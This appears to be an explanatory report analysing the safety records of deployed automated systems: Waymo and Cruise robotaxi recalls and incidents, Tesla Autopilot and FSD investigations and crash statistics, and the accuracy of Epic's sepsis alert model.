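The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it considered its software fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district had counted 20 illegal passes by early January, and at least two more followed on 12 and 14 January, nearly two months after every car had received the fix.

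### The remote assistant's answer

The incident of 12 January 2026 is the best documented, thanks to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video of the scene.

Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided Austin street with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give the car information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan,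 answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The software was right to stop the car when other drivers were going past, and to request help when it could not classify the scene with confidence. The agent made the clearest mistake, since the correct answer was yes. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent got it wrong. A poor video image would need a different remedy from a rushed or badly trained agent.

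The system's design also contributed, because one wrong answer from one agent was enough to release a car that had correctly stopped. This was the reverse of automation bias, since the car acted on a person's answer despite visible evidence against it. Waiting too long at a school bus delays the car by a few seconds, while leaving too early could kill a child, so it would be reasonable to require more evidence for driving on than for stopping. Waymo could require a second agent to agree, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm.

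The November fix changed how the software weighs being in a bus's way. It was not meant to prevent this error, in which the car drove on after a wrong answer. So even if the recall completely repaired the original defect, cars could still pass school buses.

### Whether the school bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

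Most of the incidents came after the fix, but they were spread over a much longer period. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year, including roughly 35 school weeks, passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in the first period and 60 in the second, the number per school week would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by about 60%. The fleet also drove more miles each week in 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

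Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. The total may be well above the public counts. Austin's school district had recorded 19 cases by a week after the fix was complete, presumably most of them from before it, and few of the later cases are public. Unless NHTSA left out many of the district's cases, it probably has unpublished reports.

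A fix that removed 60% of the incidents would be an improvement, but it would be inadequate if a simple change could further reduce how often the cars break the law. The query will also have to separate the causes. If most of the later cases resemble the one on 12 January, Waymo needs to change its remote assistance, and another correction to the prediction software would achieve little.

### Closed freeway lanes

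Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars entering construction zones the following spring. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

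At least one car that entered a construction zone that month had passengers. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée, said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo said in its filing that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

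The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded its cars entering closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of the later recall filings. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked these closures. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but on 9 November three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones.

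California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car on Interstate 280 that had tried to pass police vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. After the ban, Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states.

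Waymo's filings list 13 cases over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The similar counts suggest that the June fix did little, but Waymo hasn't published enough about its freeway driving to confirm this. The rate per mile fell by about 15% if the cars drove the same distance on freeways in both periods, but by more than 70% if they drove three times as far in the autumn.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the software remedy when it filed, and will keep its driverless cars off freeways until the remedy is ready.

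Recall 26E087 concerns how Waymo's robotaxis respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from the recall filing. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognised the instruction to stop but did not keep applying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

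Waymo had also recalled its fleet in May over flooded roads. In San Antonio on 20 April, the software detected deep water on a 40 mph road and slowed the car but did not stop it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Cars still entered flooded streets, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas. Earlier recalls concerned towed vehicles and poles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

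| Recall | Failure | Vehicles | Remedy and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025; more incidents, and a federal query a year later |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; service paused in two states |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software in June; new incidents from October |
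| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips; software unfinished at filing |
| November 2026 | Moving off against an officer's signal | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 |

### The Cruise crash of 2023

The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over, which is a sensible response to a minor collision. But the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

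The first impact with the woman would have been hard for any driver to avoid. The car then dragged her down the street, which was a separate failure, because most people who had just run someone over would have stayed where they were. A crash rate would include this as one injury crash whether the car had stopped at once or dragged her.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had not made the dragging clear to regulators, and it later admitted giving NHTSA a false report. Cruise's handling of the crash probably did as much damage to the company as the crash itself. Within weeks of the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision, and lost its chief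 executive, Kyle Vogt. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Why new situations keep appearing

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including where it may drive, the weather and the time of day. Waymo has repeatedly widened this domain by adding cities and freeways, and it has also put more vehicles on the road. This growth exposes the cars to unfamiliar situations.

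One reason new problems appear after deployment is that a larger fleet meets more rare events. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in m million miles is 1 − e^(−m/10). That chance is about 10% over a million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had covered without a driver by early 2023. Over the 50 million miles they drove in the second quarter of 2026, it is more than 99%, and the situation would arise about five times on average. Engineers may therefore test for years without seeing a problem that later turns up every few weeks.

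Expanding to new kinds of road also changes which situations are common, which is a form of distribution shift. Closed ramps and rolling police roadblocks are rare on city streets but a normal part of freeway driving. When the software cannot interpret what is ahead, stopping is usually reasonable on a slow street but can cause a crash on a freeway. The software therefore has to balance the danger of stopping against the danger of continuing, and the failures in the construction zones were partly due to getting this balance wrong.

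A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). That explanation fits the freeway incidents better than the first school bus cases, which began when an update changed how the cars behaved on ordinary streets. Unlike replacing a worn aircraft part, changing software can affect situations that its developers weren't trying to alter.

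Fixes are often incomplete, partly because engineers usually start from the incidents they know about, while the same dangerous behaviour can have several causes. A car may pass a school bus because the software calculates that it is in the way or because a remote assistant gives the wrong answer. A construction crew may close a lane with signs, a row of cones or a parked truck, and software that recognises one arrangement may miss another. Making the car more cautious everywhere isn't a complete answer, because a robotaxi that stopped for every stray cone on a freeway would be a hazard.

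Restricting where the cars drive avoids some of these problems, but only if the company knows where the danger is. It can exclude planned closures from the cars' map, but not closures that a crew sets up early or that police create after a crash. Keeping the cars off freeways will prevent them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it makes passengers' trips slower.

### Whether the cars are better than people near buses

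Waymo says that no collision resulted from the school bus defect or the closed-lane incidents. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but there were too few incidents for it to be very reassuring. At least 28 cases of Waymos passing school buses are known, 22 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if none of them led to a collision, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of a collision is about 10% per pass.

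A better argument that the danger was low is that Waymo's sensors still detect pedestrians while a car is passing a bus, and the fleet has far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark. A Waymo that illegally passes a bus is therefore probably less likely to hit a child than a distracted driver who does the same. But in January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

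Waymo also said in December 2025 that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. This may be true, and human drivers set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos. But one bus stop isn't enough to establish a rate, and Waymo's recall filing mentions human passing rates without giving figures.

Testing the claim requires dividing illegal passes by encounters with a stopped school bus, for both Waymos and human drivers at the same stops and times of day. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply Waymo's half of the comparison. Cameras on the buses could supply the other half, but researchers would need to count the drivers who stopped as well as those who passed. They should also leave out drivers stuck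 behind a stopped car, who could not pass.

Comparing Waymos with human drivers at stopped school buses would require only a modest amount of data. If human drivers illegally pass 1% of the stopped buses they meet and Waymos pass 0.5%, about 4,700 encounters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same approximation used for the mileage needed to compare two crash rates. A large fleet that drives during school hours should collect that many encounters far sooner than it could show a difference in serious crashes.

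Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is a poor substitute for a measured violation rate. The statement doesn't include the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met in that time. If they had met 3,000 without passing any illegally, the rule of three would put the risk of an illegal pass below about one in 1,000 per encounter. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket. Waymo found the first incident it linked to the original defect through its own monitoring, and that incident led to no citation.

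## Tesla's driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla sells driver assistance to private owners and has run a small robotaxi service since 2025. Its cars have had two Level 2 systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights. With either system, the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car, so the crash rate depends on the driver's attention as well as on the software. Better software can also make the driver less attentive.

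### Supervising a car that drives itself

A supervising driver has to notice that the software is about to make a mistake, decide that it won't correct itself, and steer or brake in time. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who looks away for three seconds travels nearly 300 feet without seeing the road. People are poor at watching for rare events. Each uneventful trip also makes looking away seem safer, and this complacency can cancel out the benefit of better software.

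In 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to such systems. Twenty volunteers drove for a month, ten in a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control and ten in a Volvo that could also keep itself in the centre of its lane. The researchers recorded how often the drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something else, such as using a phone. At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with lane centring as without it. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, and a person can watch the road with their hands off the wheel, but growing complacency would produce this pattern.

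The best-known death linked to automation complacency occurred on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

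### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. Over the next two years, it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It set aside 377 of them because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

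For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

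These drivers had all met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. The monitoring system checked for hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers because it combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use in many places. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because it switched off its steering when they tried to adjust the wheel. Rival systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed.

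The crash files are strong evidence of how Autopilot crashes happen, but not of how often they happen. They exclude all cases where a driver intervened in time, and NHTSA did not base its conclusion on a crash rate. Tesla could not supply a reliable rate because it mostly learned of crashes only when an airbag or similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-recorded crashes.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot. It disputed NHTSA's analysis but agreed to change the software. The update made warnings larger on some models. It also made the attention checks stricter just after a driver turned on Autopilot, and near traffic lights when the car was not on a highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

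Tesla also tried to reduce what engineers call mode confusion. A driver who nudged the wheel could switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control maintained the car's speed. The update offered a setting that switched off both together, but owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again.

### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 25 April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and in five the driver had apparently cancelled the steering by accident. NHTSA also tested the cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

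The 20 crashes after the recall show that it did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or 18 a month. The 20 later crashes happened over about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. That comparison is biased in the recall's favor, because the later count was preliminary and not every car had the update from the start. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, which would allow a proper comparison of crash rates.

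NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025. This shows that Tesla delivered the update, but not whether drivers became more attentive. The timeline of investigations in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to October 2026 and includes no result for the query, which had opened two and a half years earlier.

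Digital Trends wrote the article after a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on, but the car's logs may show whether it was. Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road, but it warns in its manual that the check does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

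### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two further investigations into FSD. The older one concerns sun glare, fog and dust, which can impair the cameras that FSD relies on. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before the impact or not at all, and it either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

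NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine such incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents. Tesla also said that its records did not allow it to uniformly identify all crashes that happened with FSD on, so NHTSA suspects that some are missing.

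On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) added six more recent incidents for study. The agency was still gathering evidence on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. The agency had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Most of the reports described cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove on while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since tried to fix the problem.

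These failures are harder for a driver to catch than those in most of the Autopilot crashes. An attentive driver can see a parked fire engine from a distance, but cannot tell that the software is about to pull out from a red light or swerve across the centre line. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. If they did not, better driver monitoring would do little to prevent such crashes.

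Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News of an investigation encourages people to complain, so the increase is weak evidence that violations became more common. NHTSA requested the monthly mileage driven with FSD on, which would allow it to calculate a rate per mile. The Digital Trends timeline shows no recall from either FSD investigation by October 2026.

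### Tesla's own safety reports

For years, Tesla published how many miles its cars drove on Autopilot per crash that set off an airbag or similar device. In November 2025, it introduced a more detailed page for FSD. The page classes a collision as "major" if it deploys an airbag or another single-use safety device. Tesla counts the collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, as Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* explains.

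The five-second rule stops Tesla from excluding crashes in which FSD switched off at the last moment, but it probably misses some crashes that follow a confused handover. In 12 of the 55 accidental overrides that NHTSA examined in detail, the crash did not come within five seconds of the override. NHTSA uses a 30-second window in its query into the recall.

The November 2025 figures come from Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). The February 2026 figures come from *Tesla FSD Safety Data*, a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. The mileage is the number of collisions multiplied by the miles per collision.

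| Release | Major collisions with FSD | Miles (billions) | Miles per major collision | US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 715 | 3.65 | 5,109,476 | 698,781 |
| February 2026 | 830 | 4.40 | 5,300,676 | 660,164 |

The collision rate fell by 3.6%, which is small enough to be chance. The February figures cover twelve months and include many of the miles in the November release, so subtracting one total from the other, as with Waymo, would not give the rate for the months in between.

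Tesla's claimed advantage over the US average grew from about 7.3 times to 8.0 times. More than half of that increase occurred because the US figure Tesla used became 5.8% worse.

Tesla's benchmark for the average driver looks too high. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, it assumes nearly 5 million major collisions in 3.3 trillion miles, roughly the distance Americans drive in a year. Police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. If airbags deployed in 18% of those crashes, and in every vehicle involved, they deployed in about 1.9 million vehicles. Counting seat-belt tensioner activations and unreported crashes would raise this number, but probably not by another 3 million. Tesla seems to count milder crashes for the average driver than for FSD, which would exaggerate the difference between their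 crash rates.

Koopman dismissed the November release as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He objected, among other things, that the US average reflects much older cars, typically more than 12 years old. Tesla also has no direct US count for several of its comparisons, so it estimates the average rates for highways, other roads and minor collisions from proportions in its own manually driven fleet.

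Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the same active safety features avoids most of these problems. In the February release, the manually driven cars had a major collision every 2.18 million miles, and the rate with FSD was 59% lower. Part of this gap comes from where people use FSD. EVwire reports Tesla's separate figures for 2025 as reductions of 45% on highways, 69% on main roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, which it prepared as evidence for exemption requests, these figures are based on nearly 2 billion miles, so they cover less driving than the safety page.

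Even on the same type of road, the figures compare manual driving with FSD supervised by a driver, who can avoid using it in heavy rain or take over before a difficult junction. Tesla counts a crash more than five seconds after the driver takes over as manual. The figures suggest that supervised FSD does well in the conditions where owners choose to use it, but they don't measure how well it would drive alone.

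### City driving and the 2026 crash figures

City streets have more collisions per mile than highways, so the overall rate can rise even if the software drives each kind of road as well as before. If s is the share of miles off the highway, then

overall rate = s × off-highway rate + (1 − s) × highway rate.

Villpress quotes one major collision per 2.9 million miles for FSD, which is probably Tesla's off-highway figure from November 2025. In that release, 36% of the miles were off the highway and the overall figure was 5.11 million miles per collision, so the highway figure must have been about 8.9 million. By October 2026, the off-highway share had grown to 42%. If neither rate had changed, this shift alone would have lowered the overall figure to about 4.8 million miles per collision. The collision rate would have risen 7% without any change in the software.

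The two shares come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post of 24 November by a critic of Tesla. He argues that miles per collision fell significantly, and that the decline appears in both Tesla's reports and NHTSA's crash data. From January to September 2026, NHTSA received 950 reports of crashes in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. His percentages imply about 351 such reports for the same months of 2025.

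An increase from 351 to 950 is far too large to be due to chance, but the rate rose only if mileage grew by a smaller proportion. The last column of the table gives the growth in total FSD mileage that would have kept each rate constant, allowing for the larger share of city driving.

| Type of road | Airbag crashes, Jan–Sept 2025 | Airbag crashes, Jan–Sept 2026 | Growth in total miles needed for a level rate |
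|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 206 | 536 | 2.9 times |
| Off the highway | 145 | 414 | 2.5 times |

The mileage in Tesla's releases grew by 20% between November 2025 and February 2026. If it continued to grow at that pace, it would roughly double in a year, which is not enough to keep the crash rate from rising on either type of road. The crash rate would then have risen by more than a third on highways and by about a sixth on other roads. City driving could not be the main explanation for the increase, because the rate would have risen more on highways.

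This supports the critic's claim that the rate got worse, but depends on a guess about mileage. The crash reports may also include Autopilot, while the mileage covers only FSD. Crash reporting could have changed too. If Tesla's November 2025 release covered twelve months, its own count averaged 60 major collisions a month, compared with 39 a month in the federal data for early 2025. Tesla's count includes crashes in Canada and crashes that triggered devices other than airbags, which could explain the gap. But the federal files could also have been incomplete that year, in which case some of the later increase would reflect better reporting.

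These figures don't support the claim in the post's title that FSD has become less safe than human drivers. FSD's crash rate could be higher than last year's and still be lower than theirs. If the overall rate rose by 30%, FSD would still have a major collision only about every 4 million miles, compared with every 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, although this comparison has the weaknesses already described.

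### The Austin robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat throughout 2025. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November. That is 18 crashes per million miles, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34.

The news site Electrek compared this with one crash per 200,000 miles for human drivers, a figure that includes an allowance for unreported crashes. The robotaxis' rate was 3.6 times as high, which Boshouwers rounded up to four in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*.

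The comparison counts crashes differently for robotaxis and human drivers. The nine robotaxi crashes include one with an animal and one with a fixed object in a parking lot, which many drivers would never report. The human figure is based on one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles and to include highways. The benchmark by Scanlon and colleagues, which corrects for both and adds unreported crashes, is 8.9 to 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles. The robotaxis' rate of 18 per million miles could therefore be anywhere from slightly below the human rate to about twice it.

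Another approach is to count only crashes that a person would have reported to the police. IIHS put the share of such crashes at 22% for other companies' automated cars. Applying that share to Tesla leaves two crashes, or about 4 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a similar figure for human drivers, 4.06, from the IIHS study. But the confidence interval for two crashes in 500,000 miles runs from 0.5 to 14 per million, so Tesla's rate could be far below the human rate or more than three times as high.

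The 22% may also be too low for Tesla. It comes from crashes between 2021 and 2024, when companies had to report almost any crash, however minor. All nine Austin crashes happened after NHTSA had dropped many minor crashes from its reporting requirement, so a larger share of them may have been serious enough for a police report. The monitors also make the crash rate harder to interpret. If they prevented half the crashes, the cars would have had twice as many without them.

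Only two of the nine crashes came in the last two months, which Boshouwers mentions as a possible sign of progress. If the cars drove the same distance each month, chance alone would put two or fewer of the nine crashes in those two months nearly one time in four.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis in nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 12 per million miles, with an interval of 8 to 18. This rate is lower than in 2025, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate of police-reportable crashes would be 2.6 per million miles if 22% of the crashes were police-reportable, and 6 if half were, so it could be above or below the human benchmark.

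Motorhead describes the driverless crashes as a surge because there were three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. The monthly average rose by a factor of 2.5. If the fleet's monthly mileage rose by the same factor, the crash rate did not change, but total mileage for the whole period cannot show whether that happened.

The post also identifies five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. These operators steered and braked the car, whereas Waymo's remote staff respond to the car's requests for guidance. Tesla still reported all five crashes to NHTSA with its automated system "verified engaged". Safety therefore still depends partly on people, who now have to take over a stationary car through a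 video link.

In October 2026, NHTSA confirmed it was reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The petition relies on one complaint to the agency and a few social media reports, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. Like Waymo's behaviour around school buses, such speeding would hardly affect a crash rate.

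Tesla heavily redacted its reports of the 2025 crashes. Outsiders could see, for instance, that a car hit something during a right turn, but not whether the software made the mistake, the monitor intervened too late or made things worse, or another driver was to blame. They also could not use IIHS's method to pick out the police-reportable crashes, because it requires a full description of each crash. In two of the five crashes under remote control, Tesla had left the operator out of the form's driver field, and only the written account showed the operator's role.

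## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

As with Tesla's supervised driving, the safety of a sepsis alert depends on both the software and how a person responds. The software warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. Early symptoms such as fever and nausea fit many other illnesses, so sepsis is easy to miss. According to *Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition*, a review by the US health research agency AHRQ, at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and one in three people who die in hospital had it during their stay.

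### From patient record to alert

A sepsis model takes inputs such as age, diagnoses, pulse, temperature, blood results and medication from the electronic patient record. The most widely used model comes from Epic Systems, which sells record software to more than half of American hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Each patient gets a new score every 15 minutes.

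The hospital then chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it triggers an alert. The studies pooled in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. To judge a model without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when sepsis is rare.

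### Epic's first model

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 with sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so only 12% of the alerts were correct. Of those 843 patients, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and the alert added little for most of the others.

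The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic had defined sepsis differently and that its analysis wasn't wrong. But the definition matters, because a model that predicts when doctors will order antibiotics can score well while flagging only patients they already suspect have sepsis.

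The first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A 2024 study tested predictions made before such clues were available, and two later papers summarise it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the 2024 study's researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, gives 63% for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% for those made before a blood culture. The summaries differ, but the lower figure in each is only slightly above or below chance.

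Other hospitals had similar results on average. The meta-analysis pooled data on 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between sites. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is probably because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill.

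### The arrival of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many.

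Part of this rise came from a fall in the number of patients, which dropped by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have triggered alerts, the daily number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. But daily alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363, so even on that assumption, the fall in patients explains less than half of the increase in the share.

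The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so their high scores may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert could prompt treatment with antibiotics, which don't work against a virus.

### Epic's revised model

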